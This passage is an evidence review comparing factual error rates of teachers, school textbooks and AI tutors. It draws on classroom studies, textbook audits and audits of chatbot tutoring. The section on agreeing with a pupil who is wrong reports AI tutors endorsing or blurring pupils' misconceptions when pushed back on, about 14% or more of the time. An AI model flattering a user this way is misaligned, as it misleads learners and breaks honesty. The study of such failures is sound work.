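The kits may not explain the whole difference, since teachers who like science may also be the ones who sign up for the training. Still, the finding fits what developers already do with AI tutors. Asher and colleagues gave Gemini the correct equation and a worked explanation for the fencing problem, much like giving a teacher a kit. Such a tutor should be compared with a teacher who has good materials, who is likely to be more accurate than a teacher without them.

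### Errors and pupils' results

Blazar tested whether pupils learn less from teachers who make more errors, using data on 111 teachers and 3,203 pupils. Comparing classes directly would mislead, because schools may give stronger teachers the stronger pupils. He therefore averaged the error scores of all the teachers in a grade and compared grades and years within the same school, since schools can choose a pupil's class but can rarely change the pupil's grade. He also adjusted for pupils' earlier test results and backgrounds.

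Pupils whose teachers scored one standard deviation worse on errors had maths results 0.05 standard deviations lower, equivalent to the gap between the 50th and 48th percentiles. The estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It shrinks to about 0.035 when Blazar controls for teachers' knowledge, and to 0.03 when he also controls for their qualifications, experience and preparation. With all these controls, the plausible range runs from a loss of about 0.10 to a gain of about 0.04.

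The shrinkage has two possible explanations. Errors may do little harm themselves but be more common among teachers who know less maths and teach worse in other ways. Or weak knowledge may harm pupils partly through errors, in which case adjusting for knowledge hides some of the effect he wanted to measure. Blazar says he cannot distinguish between these explanations. His score also combines major errors, imprecise language and unclear teaching, and the last two were much more common in the lessons that Hill and colleagues analysed. A rule about AI tutors that tell pupils false things would need to be based on an estimate for major errors alone, which his score cannot provide.

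For comparison, pupils whose teachers got them to explain and reason had results about 0.10 standard deviations higher, and that estimate was much more stable when Blazar controlled for the other factors.

### Errors that teachers do not notice

A teacher can correct an error only if someone notices it. For his doctoral thesis, *Gaps in Science Content Knowledge Encountered During Teaching Practice*, Kinghorn (2013) watched six early-career science teachers in American middle schools teach on two days each, then played back clips and asked what they had been thinking. He was looking for things that a teacher needed to know for the lesson but didn't.

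The teachers recognised 34 (65%) of 52 gaps in their knowledge of the science itself. They recognised seven of the eight gaps revealed by failed experiments, which are hard to miss. They recognised only eight of the 19 revealed by their own errors in class, because a teacher who says something false usually believes it.

One teacher, whom Kinghorn calls Ms Mepps, asked how to separate aluminium from lead. A pupil suggested a magnet and she agreed, although a magnet attracts neither metal. Her answer key, which came from a colleague, also contained errors. She told a class that humidity is air dissolved in water, a definition she also got from a colleague. Another teacher could not get a home-made battery to work. A pupil correctly suggested that the paper between the metal plates was too dry. The teacher praised the idea but never tried wetting the paper, and the batteries in her last class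 failed too.

Two of the teachers ran into far more gaps on the day they had prepared less, and one of them was reading the lesson manual as the class began.

Six teachers are too few to give a general rate, and Ms Mepps made more than half of the classroom errors. Deciding what counts as a gap also takes judgement. A second coder agreed with Kinghorn on 83% of the events they both checked, but much of that agreement could be chance, as with the maths raters. His evidence is most useful as a warning against assuming that human teachers catch their own mistakes, since this small group missed more than half of theirs.

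### What teachers tell pupils about climate change

Some errors are not slips at all, because the teacher means to say them. Plutzer, Hannah and colleagues (2016), in *Mixed Messages*, surveyed 1,500 American middle- and high-school science teachers during the 2014–15 school year. About three-quarters covered recent global warming. The researchers asked whether teachers emphasised the scientific consensus that human emissions are the main cause, and whether they emphasised that "many scientists" think the causes are natural. Among those who taught the subject, the answers were:

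| What the teacher emphasised | Share of teachers |
|---|---|
| The consensus on human causes only | 54% |
| Both the consensus and natural causes | 31% |
| Natural causes only | 10% |
| Neither | 5% |

So 41% were giving pupils a false or misleading picture of what climate scientists think. Many of them did not know how strong the scientific consensus was. Inside Climate News' *Majority of Science Teachers Are Teaching Climate Change, but Not Always Correctly* reports that only 30% of middle-school teachers and 45% of high-school teachers surveyed could say. Fewer than half of all the teachers had attended even one college lecture on climate change. Teachers who were more sceptical of government were also less likely to know what climate scientists think.

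The figures come from teachers' own accounts, and 37% of those contacted replied. Some who ticked the "many scientists" statement may have raised the idea to rebut it, which would make 41% too high. But teachers who knew the survey was about climate change may have described their lessons too favourably.

*Climate change education in U.S. middle schools* (Plutzer, Branch and Townley, 2024) compared national surveys from 2014 and 2019 and found significant progress, but mixed messages were still common.

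It is not clear how much of this reaches pupils. Stevenson, Peterson and Bradshaw (2016), in *How Climate Change Beliefs among U.S. Teachers Do and Do Not Translate*, surveyed 24 middle-school science teachers in North Carolina and 369 of their pupils. Teachers' beliefs about whether humans cause warming were unrelated to their pupils' beliefs. But only 12% of the pupils, about 44 children, had a teacher who thought humans were responsible, so the study had very little chance of detecting a difference. It also measured what teachers believed, which may differ from what they said in class.

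A human baseline for accuracy in science depends heavily on the topic. A teacher may be reliable on photosynthesis but consistently wrong about the climate, and an average over the whole syllabus would hide the difference.

### Human tutors working one to one

None of these researchers counted the errors human tutors make with a single pupil, although England's government asks AI tools for quality similar to one-to-one tutoring. Error rates from whole-class lessons are a doubtful substitute. In the lessons that Hill and colleagues filmed, the teacher had complete control of the content in 61% of segments. A tutor spends more of the lesson responding to the pupil's own work, and so has more chances to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. But a tutor can also see at once that a pupil is lost, and may go back and find the mistake. The lesson data don't show which effect is stronger.

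Tutors' backgrounds also vary more than teachers' do. One tutor may be a retired maths teacher and another a student who tutors on Saturdays, so a single error rate for "human tutors" would describe neither well.

A tutoring company that keeps transcripts could fill much of this gap cheaply. It would need to mix its human tutors' sessions with an AI tutor's conversations on the same topics, remove the names, and have raters apply the same rules to both.

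## Audits of textbooks

A textbook is easier to check than a lesson because anyone can reread it. The same mistake appears in every copy, so education authorities and scientists have put a lot of work into finding errors. They have produced long lists of mistakes but very few error rates.

### Twelve science books

The best-known audit covered 12 physical science textbooks that American pupils aged about 11 to 14 used in the late 1990s. An estimated 80% of American middle-school pupils used these books, according to Galley (2001), in *Middle School Science Texts Full of Errors, Review Finds*. John Hubisz, a physicist at North Carolina State University, led the audit with a grant from the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, and it made headlines in January 2001. He recruited six members of a physics teachers' committee, a parent, and a recent graduate who had gone into teaching (Hubisz 2003,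 *Middle-School Texts Don’t Make the Grade*). The work took two years according to Galley and two and a half according to Wong, in *Science Textbooks Fail Students*.

The reviewers read line by line and recorded every error except typos. Their list ran to more than 500 pages, which Hubisz cut to 100 for the published report. He judged none of the 12 books acceptable.

Many of the errors were plain false statements. One book said that gravity on the Moon is a sixth as strong as on Earth because the Moon has a sixth of Earth's mass. The figure for gravity is correct, but the Moon has only about 1/81 of Earth's mass. Surface gravity also depends on the distance to the centre, and the Moon's radius is 27% of Earth's, so its surface gravity is (1/81) ÷ 0.27², or about a sixth of Earth's. A pupil who applied the book's reasoning to Mars, which has about a tenth of Earth's mass, would conclude that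 gravity there is a tenth of Earth's, when it is more than a third.

Pictures and exercises had errors too. *Errant Texts* (Raloff, 2001) describes a photograph of rubber at the bottom of a container of glycerin, although glycerin is denser and the rubber would float. One exercise asked for a volume but gave only two of the three dimensions. *Review of Middle School Physical Science Texts* (Hubisz) reports that many of the answers to the pupils' questions in one teacher's edition were wrong, so a teacher marking from it would reject correct work.

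Hubisz gives no overall rate of errors per page, but he reports almost 20 errors in figures in 100 pages of one Glencoe book and more than 30 in the rest of it. He thought this was the best of the widely used books. But his examples of errors include photographs that don't clearly show the difference between the Appalachians and the Rockies, which is a weakness but hardly a false statement.

A few of the reported errors are doubtful. The reviewers marked one book wrong for putting Isaac Newton's birth in 1642 instead of 1643. He was born on 25 December 1642 by the calendar England used at the time, and on 4 January 1643 by the modern one.

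Books for older pupils did better. Clifford Swartz, a physicist at Stony Brook, led 14 reviewers through seven high-school physics books and found really major mistakes in only one. Raloff reports that Swartz credited the physicists who had helped write and produce the books for this. By contrast, several people listed as authors of the middle-school books told Hubisz that they had not written them, and some did not know they were listed. A school that wants to use a textbook as a baseline has to specify which one, just as it has to specify which teachers.

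### Errors per page

An audit gives an error rate only if the auditor also records how much text they read. *States Setting Strategies To Reduce Mistakes in Textbooks* (Manzo, 1999) reports that mathematicians reviewing books for California found errors on 50 pages of a 200-page maths text. Mistakes across the books ranged from a missing equals sign to an unclear explanation of the quadratic equation. A state official mentioned the 200-page book because it had shocked her, so it is probably one of the worst.

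Alshatri and Farouq (2026), in *Errors, Representations, and Instructional Coherence in a Secondary Mathematics Textbook*, went page by page through the official grade 10 maths book that schools in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq used from 2015 to 2025. They recorded the location of each error, described the problem and gave a correction. They sorted the errors into wrongly solved examples, gaps in the teaching, printing errors and poor translation. They found 11 errors and classed 10 as major, meaning that the error could cause misconceptions or seriously hinder understanding.

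One error was in a worked example that solves the inequality h/3 ≥ 33. Multiplying both sides by 3 gives h ≥ 99, but the book multiplied the left side by 3 and the right side by 1/3. A pupil who continued from that line would get h ≥ 11.

Other "major" errors are much milder. Three are questions in poor English, and one is an exercise with no solution that appears before the book explains that this can happen. By my reading of the list, five of the 11 entries contain a mathematical error: two worked examples, two entries for graphs with the negative x-axis on the right, and one entry for a pair of questions that ask for y instead of x. The auditors also made a mistake in one of their suggested rewordings, which describes a lung cancer patient as "infected".

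Alshatri and Farouq do not give the book's length, but the last error is on page 326, so the book has at least that many pages. It therefore averages at most one listed error every 30 pages.

| Book | What the auditors counted | Errors per 100 pages |
|---|---|---|
| California maths text, 1999 | Pages with any error | 25 |
| Glencoe science book, 1998 | Errors in figures only | Almost 20 |
| Kurdistan maths book | All listed errors | At most 3.4 |
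| Kurdistan maths book | Mathematical errors only | At most 1.5 |

Errors per word give a rough comparison between these books and an AI tutor. If a page holds 300 words and a tutor's message 40, the Kurdistan book has one mathematical error about every 20,000 words. The Eedi tutor's drafts, with one faulty message in about 720, had one about every 29,000 words. Both word counts are guesses and the Eedi figure is a minimum error rate, so the two are too close to rank. But a tutor that was wrong in 1% of its messages would make an error every 4,000 words, and would very probably be less accurate than the Kurdistan book.

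Auditors also miss errors, and two people who read the same book separately can estimate how many. If one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, the second reader caught 30% of the first reader's errors. If her 30 errors are also 30% of the total, the book has about 100. The two lists together contain 58, so the readers missed about 42. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly. The estimate will be too low if some errors are easier to spot than others, because both readers will find the easy ones. Hubisz had at least two reviewers for each major book, so his team could have made this calculation. Alshatri and Farouq went through their book repeatedly but do not report comparing separate lists.

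### The Texas count

In 2007 reviewers counted 109,263 errors in maths books that publishers wanted to sell to Texas primary schools. The St. Louis Skeptical Society's *More about Texas* (2007) attributes more than 86,000 of them, almost 80%, to Houghton Mifflin. The errors included wrong sums, answers printed in pupils' books that belonged in the teacher's edition, and bad grammar in the Spanish versions. The total was about five times the previous year's.

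The Texas figure, like the Eedi figure, is a count of errors in drafts. No pupil had used the books. Texas was reviewing them for use from autumn 2008, according to a news report quoted in Downes's *School Textbooks Rife with Errors, Tentatively Approved*. Publishers faced a fine of $5,000 per error, which would have come to $546 million, but Plait points out in *Texas textbooks technically taxed* that they would pay only for errors still there when classes began. The year before, Texas had imposed a single $5,000 fine. The Texas State Board of Education adopted Houghton Mifflin's maths programme on 16 November 2007, according to its *Conforming List, Instructional Materials Adopted By The State Board of Education* (2008).

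Press accounts do not make clear whether the reviewers counted a repeated error every time it appeared, but the size of the total suggests that they did. A maths programme for six grades, with teacher's guides, workbooks and Spanish versions, might run to 10,000 pages. At that length, 86,000 errors would average nearly nine per page, which is hard to believe unless the same wrong symbol or heading recurs throughout the series.

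*Texas Assesses $860,000 in New Fines For Textbook Errors* (Viadero, 1992) reports that publishers had already complained in 1992 that the state counted some errors twice, once in the pupil's edition and once in the teacher's. Under rules printed in the Texas Register (1994), the state counted such a pair as one error when setting fines, and it still does under *Administrative Penalty* in the Texas Administrative Code. Reviewers adding up a total for the press may not have followed the rule for fines.

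The same uncertainty arose in 2026 over Bluebonnet Learning, a reading and maths curriculum that the state's education agency developed. This time the errors had reached pupils. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the agency asked to make about 4,200 corrections, of which 547 replaced pictures with licensing problems. Others fixed typos, formatting and wrong page numbers, and teachers had also complained about incorrect answer keys. But the agency's spokesman told the Associated Press that there were about 1,900 changes, including duplicates across teacher guides and workbooks, and that most were not responses to factual errors. Four other publishers requested 16 corrections in total, but Bluebonnet has many more parts than their products.

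### Disputed errors

Some people who look for errors in textbooks have other reasons to dislike the books. According to the Texas House Research Organization, the debate over textbooks shifted towards factual errors after Texas restricted the state board's powers over them in 1995. So a campaigner who objects to a chapter on global warming has a good reason to present the objection as a correction. FreedomWorks' *State told proposed textbooks biased, flawed* describes a hearing at which conservative groups told the board that new science books were full of factual errors and biased in favour of environmentalism.

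The campaign group Textbook Trust sent Steven Dutch, an earth scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Green Bay, a list of 29 alleged errors in a school earth science book, apparently because he had criticised textbook publishing. In *Policing The Textbook Police*, Dutch classes three of the complaints as correct and significant, eight as correct but pedantic, six as based on faulty logic or a misreading, and nine as flatly wrong. He leaves the other three unclassified. One pedantic complaint is that the book gives Africa as 15 times the size of Greenland instead of 14. The wrong ones include claims that water does not expand when heated and that carbon dioxide has no liquid state.

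Dutch found 11 of the 29 complaints valid and only about one in ten important. He suspected the group of hostility to environmental topics. He was the only judge, and another group's complaints might well be more accurate, but an unchecked count from campaigners could be several times too high.

A publisher's agreement to change a passage doesn't prove that the passage was wrong. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, listed 533 factual errors in 26 social studies books, about 20 a book, and reported that close to 70% led to changes. But a publisher with a state contract at stake may make a harmless change to avoid an argument. In the Texas Education Agency's *Proclamation 2024* (2023), a reviewer wanted "are" changed to "is" in the sentence "Day and night are a pattern". The publisher agreed, though either verb is defensible.

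People also disagree about how much a textbook can simplify. Manzo reports that Howard Lyon, a music teacher in Pennsylvania, found more than 100 errors in Prentice Hall's *Exploring Physical Science*. The publisher agreed to pay for a correction booklet, but a spokeswoman for its parent company, Pearson Education, said that some of his points were about how much detail suits young pupils. That is a reasonable defence of a simplification, but it doesn't cover the whole book, in which Hubisz's team of physics specialists also found hundreds of errors.

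### Later editions

School textbooks can still contain many errors after several editions. Hubisz's team reviewed the 1995, 1997 and 1999 editions of *Exploring Physical Science*, and Raloff reports that the team found hundreds of errors in even the latest. New printings generally had some corrections and often more errors, Hubisz writes. One publisher captioned a photograph of the singer Linda Ronstadt as a vacuum triode, an early electronic component, and in the next edition as a silicon crystal.

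In 1992, Texas found errors in 27 new textbook editions that the publishers had already certified as error-free. It fined the publishers $3,000 for each factual error and $1,000 for each technical one, for a total of $860,000. That amounts to between about 287 errors, if all were factual, and 860, if all were technical. The average was therefore between 11 and 32 errors per book, or fewer without the double counting. The board's chairwoman told Viadero that these errors would not cause substantial misunderstandings and considered them less blatant than those in earlier versions of the history books. The earlier corrections seem to have removed the worst errors but left many small ones.

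The expectation is more realistic for university textbooks, which Hubisz considers mostly very accurate. They have a named author, and colleagues who teach from the book report its mistakes promptly. Much of this evidence is more than 20 years old. In *More Than Texts Need Reform in Middle Schools*, Schwartz (2003) agreed with Hubisz about the errors but asked whether he had looked for recent improvement, since California had tightened its textbook selection in 2000.

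Textbooks can contain errors even after a large-scale check before publication. The Texas Education Agency's *Inventory of Known Textbook Errors* lists mistakes that teachers and others found in published books. Some are in primary maths books copyrighted 2008 and 2009, which probably went through the 2007 review. A second-grade teacher's edition gives the answer to one question as 1/8 instead of 5/8.

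### How long corrections take

Most evidence on correction times comes from rules and individual cases, so it can't provide an average. Texas gives a publisher 60 days from learning of a factual error to correct it and supply corrective material to schools. Corrections to the Bluebonnet curriculum took longer. Schools began using it in the 2025–26 school year, and the state education board approved the corrections on 25 February 2026 (Edison, 2026, *Texas education board approves 4,200 corrections in Bible-infused curriculum*). The state education agency promised to update the online version within 30 days but gave no date for the printed books.

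In *Error carried forward*, Marshall (2022), a British teacher, recalls phoning a publisher about 15 or so wrong answers in a new physics book and soon receiving a list of corrections. He later reported errors in a new primary curriculum, including statements that Earth's mantle is liquid and that Mars has no atmosphere, but after a year and a half he had made little progress.

Bad publicity helps get textbook errors corrected. In 2015 a pupil in Texas noticed that a caption in a McGraw-Hill geography book described enslaved Africans as "workers". Texas alone had 100,000 copies of the book. KIOS (2015) reports that the publisher offered schools free corrected copies or a sticker to cover the caption.

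Corrections do not always reach the people using a textbook. The Texas Education Agency's *Public Hearing Regarding Instructional Materials Submitted for Adoption* (2006) records a complaint from Harvey Haas, a maths tutor who had reported two errors in a textbook. The publisher fixed them in later editions but never listed them on its website, so people with the old book never found out. A board member replied that correction sheets were not getting to teachers. Hubisz found schools still using science books more than ten years old, so corrections in newer editions would not reach their pupils.

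Open textbooks, which are free to read online, avoid part of this delay. According to Books4Languages' *Report a Textbook Error*, expert review of a reported error can take a few weeks, after which the publisher changes the online text. Mavs Open Press' *Errata and Versioning History* publicly logs changes to one such book. The press corrects the web version first and the downloadable files only when it releases a new version, so a pupil with a saved copy may keep the error for longer.

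### From errors on the page to harm

None of these audits measured what pupils learned. Alshatri and Farouq leave that to future research. Hubisz argues that early misconceptions are very hard to dislodge, which may be true, but his team tested no pupils.

A textbook error probably does more harm when the teacher can't spot it. When Marshall's seven-year-olds read aloud that the mantle is liquid rock, he told them it was a mistake. A teacher who knew less science might have repeated it. Raloff quotes the president of the National Science Teachers Association as saying that teachers who did not major in science also rely more on the textbook.

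Hill and colleagues' raters counted errors that teachers read out from a book as the teachers' own, so the human baseline for lessons already includes some textbook errors. Adding a separate error rate for the textbook would count them twice. A pupil working alone from the book meets only the book's errors but has no teacher to catch them. A developer who gives an AI tutor a publisher's worked solutions may also pass on any mistakes in them.

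Removing every error might not make a book teach well. Project 2061, an education programme of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reviewed how well ten middle-school science books teach. Its director told Raloff that pupils would not learn from the books even if the science were completely accurate. To find out how much harm the errors do, researchers would have to give some classes the faulty page and others a corrected one, then test both.

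## Audits of what AI tutors tell students

An AI tutor writes a new reply for every pupil, so to measure its error rate, auditors have to collect conversations and judge the replies one by one. Because this takes skilled reviewers a lot of time, some researchers have checked only part of the output, and others have left most of the judging to a second language model. The error rates they report range from 0.14% to more than 60%.

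### Five errors in 3,617 drafts

The lowest error rate comes from a supervised trial that Google and Eedi ran in five UK schools in May and June 2025. LearnLM, which Google built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, drafted the messages to students. The paper on the trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, prints all five drafts that the audit found faulty.

| Error in the draft | Teacher's correction | Researchers' label |
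|---|---|---|
| Quoted the pupil's answer as "Certain" | "Impossible" | Hallucination |
| Gave the value of the pupil's answer, option C, as 0.3 | 0.5 | Hallucination |
| Asked for "those three numbers" | "those two numbers" | Hallucination |
| Gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 | 3 | Mathematical error |
| Contained the Chinese word for "triangle" | Deleted the word | Language error |

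The one error classed as mathematical may have been a misquotation of the pupil. The draft read "So you're saying the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2?", and the teacher changed only the last number, so the pupil had probably answered 3, correctly. If so, four of the five errors were failures to keep track of the conversation, and none was a mistake in maths.

The published error rate of 0.1% is a minimum because it divides the five errors by all 3,617 drafts, although the audit covered only the 926 that teachers had changed. After the trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted these 926 by the likely reason for the change, two researchers refined the categories, and two teachers checked every pair of original and edited messages for harmful or false content. Teachers may well have missed a few false statements in the 2,691 drafts they sent unchanged, since 82% of the teachers named supporting several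 pupils at once as the tool's most useful feature.

Among the drafts that got a second look, the error rate was 5 in 926, or 0.54%. Applying that rate to every draft gives about 20 errors, or one in 185 drafts. This should overstate the total, because teachers presumably approved fewer bad drafts than they edited.

A looser definition of error would raise the figure further. The researchers classified 33.6% of the changes, about 311, as "factual or contextual clarity". In their example, the draft asked a pupil what subtracting 0 from 20 meant, and the teacher changed the question to how many students were in the class. That draft is confusing but contains nothing false. If one in ten of the 311 changes corrected something false, the total would rise to 36 errors, or 1% of all drafts.

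The model's task was also easy. Besides the note on the pupil's misconception, the prompt gave it a worked solution, so it never had to solve a problem itself. In the sample prompt, a pupil has to evaluate 2r² − 4r when r = −2, and the prompt includes the full working to the answer, 16. The prompt also called for short questions, which left little room for a false statement.

The trial's main analysis covers 467 supervised sessions, so five faulty drafts mean that at most about 1% of sessions contained a known error.

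### A statistics exam with the answers supplied

An AI tutor can give wrong feedback even when it has the right answers. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, 70 students at the University of Munich took an old statistics exam as practice. OpenAI's GPT-4 received each task with the lecturers' solution, the marking guidelines and the student's answer, then wrote feedback. The researcher who marks the real exam read all 2,389 pieces of feedback, and a colleague checked the ones the first researcher had flagged. They found errors in 167 pieces (7.0%), an average of more than two per student.

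Two of the 38 tasks accounted for 64 of the errors, and 13 tasks had none. In one of the two, GPT-4 gave 34 students the wrong quartiles because it kept using an old table after the exam had introduced a new one in the previous question. In the other, a variable recorded whether a household had any children, and GPT-4 treated it as the number of children. Without these two tasks, the error rate would be about 4.5%.

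Some errors in the feedback came from the supplied solution. Ten students correctly wrote that each extra euro of income was associated with 0.3021 euros more spending on holidays, but GPT-4 marked them wrong because the solution sheet gave the figure as 30 cents. In another task, the sheet used a short formula for the chi-squared statistic, and 14 pieces of feedback included that formula while explaining a different, longer method.

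Feedback on wrong answers contained errors 11% of the time, compared with 2.6% for right answers, probably because a wrong answer needs more explanation. Pupils in the Eedi trial usually used the tutor just after getting a question wrong, so 11% is the fairer figure to compare with that trial.

The researchers used a broad definition of error, so their count of 167 includes misspelt technical terms, English words in German feedback, and birds and fish that GPT-4 added to a table about cats and dogs. Students would notice most of these. The researchers worry more about fluent explanations that get a concept wrong, such as feedback that confused ordinal variables (whose categories have an order) with nominal ones (whose categories don't). Students probably wouldn't notice those, and 93% of the participants who answered a survey rated the feedback useful.

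The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023 and the exam from January 2024, so 7% is a poor guide to current models. The causes of the errors may persist, though. A newer model could still misread an exam whose data change halfway through, or reject a right answer because the solution sheet uses different units.

### Chatbots that teachers set up themselves

Unlike the Munich exam, in which researchers chose the tasks, *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots in ordinary use, where nobody checked replies before learners read them. University and college teachers had built the chatbots on Playlab, a non-profit platform, by writing instructions in plain language and often attaching a syllabus or textbook. The study covers 900 conversations that the intended users, mostly students, had with 35 of these chatbots between February 2025 and July 2026.

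They found incorrect content in 91 conversations, or 10.1%. They counted false, invented or miscalculated information and misjudged student answers. In the example from their coding rules, a chatbot says the derivative of x³ is 3x, when it is 3x², and confirms the wrong answer when the student repeats it.

A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, did nearly all the judging. To check it, two researchers separately coded 45 conversations for 29 kinds of failure. Their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they settled their differences, the model agreed with their joint verdict at 0.85. But both figures pool all 29 kinds of failure. If one conversation in ten contains incorrect content, only four or five of the 45 would, which is too few to show how well the model spots false statements.

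The researchers classed eight of the 35 chatbots as mainly helping students learn, and the rest gave out information or helped with tasks. Five chatbots accounted for 56% of the conversations, so a few badly built ones could change the overall rate a lot. Most of the 35 ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the researchers exported the data, but earlier conversations probably used older models.

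Liu and colleagues then tried to reduce the failures. They paid 200 American college students to play the intended user of one of the ten busiest chatbots. Half used the original chatbot, and half used a version with extra instructions to keep its claims within the available evidence, check its calculations, admit uncertainty and give shorter replies. Incorrect content appeared in 10.3% of conversations with the original and 2.1% with the modified version. The plausible range for the reduction is 2.6 to 14.1 percentage points. Part of the reduction may be due to shorter replies containing fewer statements. The modified version also gave away a full solution too early more often, in 9.8% of conversations compared with 6.0% for the original.

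### Agreeing with a pupil who is wrong

A tutor can mislead a pupil by agreeing with the pupil's own mistake. Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, call such replies "agreeable inaccuracies". Their example is a tutor that praises a pupil's insight that ice freezes at 32°C. They blame training that rewards phrases like "That's a good try" over "That's not correct".

Researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to search conversations for replies in which the tutor agreed with something false the pupil had said. Four small models trained for tutoring produced between 0.27 and 0.62 such replies per 1,000 words, or one every 1,600 to 3,700 words. Two models without that training had higher published rates, 1.2 and 1.5, but each rate comes from a single error in fewer than 900 words. The rates also depend on how often the pupil, played here by another language model, says something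 false.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, controlled for this by scripting the pupil. In each of their dialogues, the pupil states a misconception, the tutor replies, the pupil pushes back, and the tutor replies again. Only the second reply counts. They gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 2,268 dialogues in six subjects, and each model endorsed or blurred over the misconception about 14% of the time. The models gave way to different kinds of pressure:

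| How the pupil pushes back | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Uses advanced jargon that does not apply at this level | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Says that notes or a teacher back them up | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asks not to be told they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

These rates depend heavily on the judge. The two models that wrote the replies also judged them. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies and 5.3% of Claude's, while Claude flagged 14.1% of GPT-5.2's and 13.9% of its own. Kasneci and Kasneci read all 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and found that the tutor had given way in 520. They then read 98 replies that both judges had passed and found that the tutor had given way in ten. If it gave way in the same share of all the replies that both judges passed, the true rate is about 23%, with a plausible range of 19% to 29%.

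The test's designers also made these final decisions, and they describe many of the cases as a grey area where a reply mixes correction with reassurance. Some teachers would pass a few of these replies. A tutor that defers to a pupil's notes may also be following the class teacher's notation or definitions, which is often sensible.

The 14% applies only when a pupil defends a mistake. If pupils do that in one message out of 20, the tutor would give way in about 0.7% of its replies, which is still five times the error rate of the Eedi drafts.

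### Missing mistakes and inventing them

Tests on written transcripts suggest that current chatbots rarely miss pupils' mistakes in maths. Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation*, gave four chatbots the same tutoring conversations and asked each for the tutor's next reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the pupil's mistake in 91.5% of cases, ChatGPT 5.5 Instant in 98%, DeepSeek V4 Flash in 98.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 100%. They were worse at pointing to where the mistake was, scoring from 72.5% to 78%.

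The researchers trained a small language model to score the replies. It was right about 92% of the time when judging whether a reply identified the mistake, so the gap between 98% and 100% isn't meaningful. Nearly every conversation in the test also ends with a pupil's mistake or confusion, so a program that always answered "Not quite, look again" would score very well, even though it would reject every correct answer in a real lesson. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI tutors treat different groups of pupils fairly, is stricter. It doesn't count asking a pupil to go back over the steps as recognising the mistake unless the reply addresses the error itself.

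Results from a classroom were far worse. For *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler recorded 23 German pupils aged 9 to 13 as they worked in Scratch, a programming language in which children snap blocks together on screen. Each pupil talked to a voice version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the task description but no solution and could see the program only as an image on the shared screen.

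Of the tutor's 1,170 turns about the task, 17.0% contained a central factual error, and another 19.1% were imprecise or misleading. For example, the tutor told one pupil that the "repeat" block was among the blue blocks, when it is orange. In 603 turns, either the pupil had a mistake to discuss or the tutor claimed there was one. The tutor missed a real mistake in 371 of these turns (61.5%) and diagnosed one that did not exist in 48. It therefore missed about two-thirds of the real mistakes.

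These figures need careful interpretation because the researchers coded every turn. If a pupil's program stayed broken for ten turns and the tutor never mentioned the fault, that could count as ten misses. Some turns counted as misses were correct statements about something else. Hill and colleagues' raters treated human teachers more leniently, counting a pupil's mistake against the teacher only if it was still uncorrected at the end of the lesson. The main coder in Germany had also taught the children and run the sessions, and the researchers give no figure for agreement between coders.

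Even so, the classroom clearly made the tutor worse. In a pilot, an adult in a quiet room with a good microphone described one planted mistake at a time, and the tutor missed 15.7% of the mistakes, compared with 61.5% in class. Pupils in class often answered in three words or fewer, and "yes" was their most common reply. In one exchange, a pupil said "yes" and the tutor confirmed that the blocks were nested correctly when the screen showed they weren't. The model used in class was only a slightly newer version, so the setting probably explains most of the change. An audit that uses typed questions from adults may therefore be a very poor guide to how a voice tutor will do with eleven-year-olds.

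Researchers have given less attention to tutors rejecting correct work. In the Scratch lessons, the 48 invented mistakes made up 4.1% of all turns. *StudentBench* (2026) gave people practising for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, a button for disagreeing with the marked answer. They pressed it on 2.4% of 21,769 maths problems and 0.5% of 23,694 verbal ones. These are not error rates, because some learners were surely wrong to object and others must have accepted a bad marking without noticing. But disputes are easy to collect, and a tutor company could have a teacher check a sample of them.

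Human tutors misjudge pupils too. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) examined how computer science students reacted to tutors they saw as human or as AI. Students reported five mistakes in each condition. One AI tutor accepted an answer that got the effect of a piece of code backwards. A human tutor marked a correct answer wrong, then noticed and reversed the decision. Ten reports are far too few to compare error rates.

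The best study so far, *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025), compares the quality of replies from expert tutors, novice tutors and seven older language models to the same maths mistakes. Annotators had scored each reply on whether it identified the mistake, located it, gave guidance and made the next step clear. Experts scored well above novices, the larger models came close to the experts, and the weakest model did about as badly as the novices. The human baseline is therefore probably lower at a school that uses students as tutors than at one with qualified teachers. However, the novices answered only 76 of the 296 conversations, and the combined score doesn't show how often anyone said something false.

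### Why the rates differ

The accuracy of AI tutors varies widely by model. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, GPT-5 checked 1,000 tutoring replies from each of several models. It judged 96.2% of its own replies factually correct, against 38.1% for the small GPT-4.1-nano and under 14% for two small open models. GPT-5 may have rated its own replies too generously, but not by enough to explain a gap that size. A school therefore learns little from hearing that an AI tutor passed an audit unless it knows which model it will get, and a company can switch to a cheaper model after the audit.

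Older error rates were mostly much higher. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that 59% of ChatGPT's feedback to maths pupils was incorrect. A 2024 study that the Munich researchers review found that a third of the model's feedback needed major revision or a complete rewrite. In 2025 Jacobs and Kiesler reported that a voice tutor for programming, running on a model from October 2024, gave wrong feedback in 119 of 416 cases (28.6%). These figures are too old to use as the error rate of a tutor on sale now. Even the more recent audits tested models that are behind the best available today.

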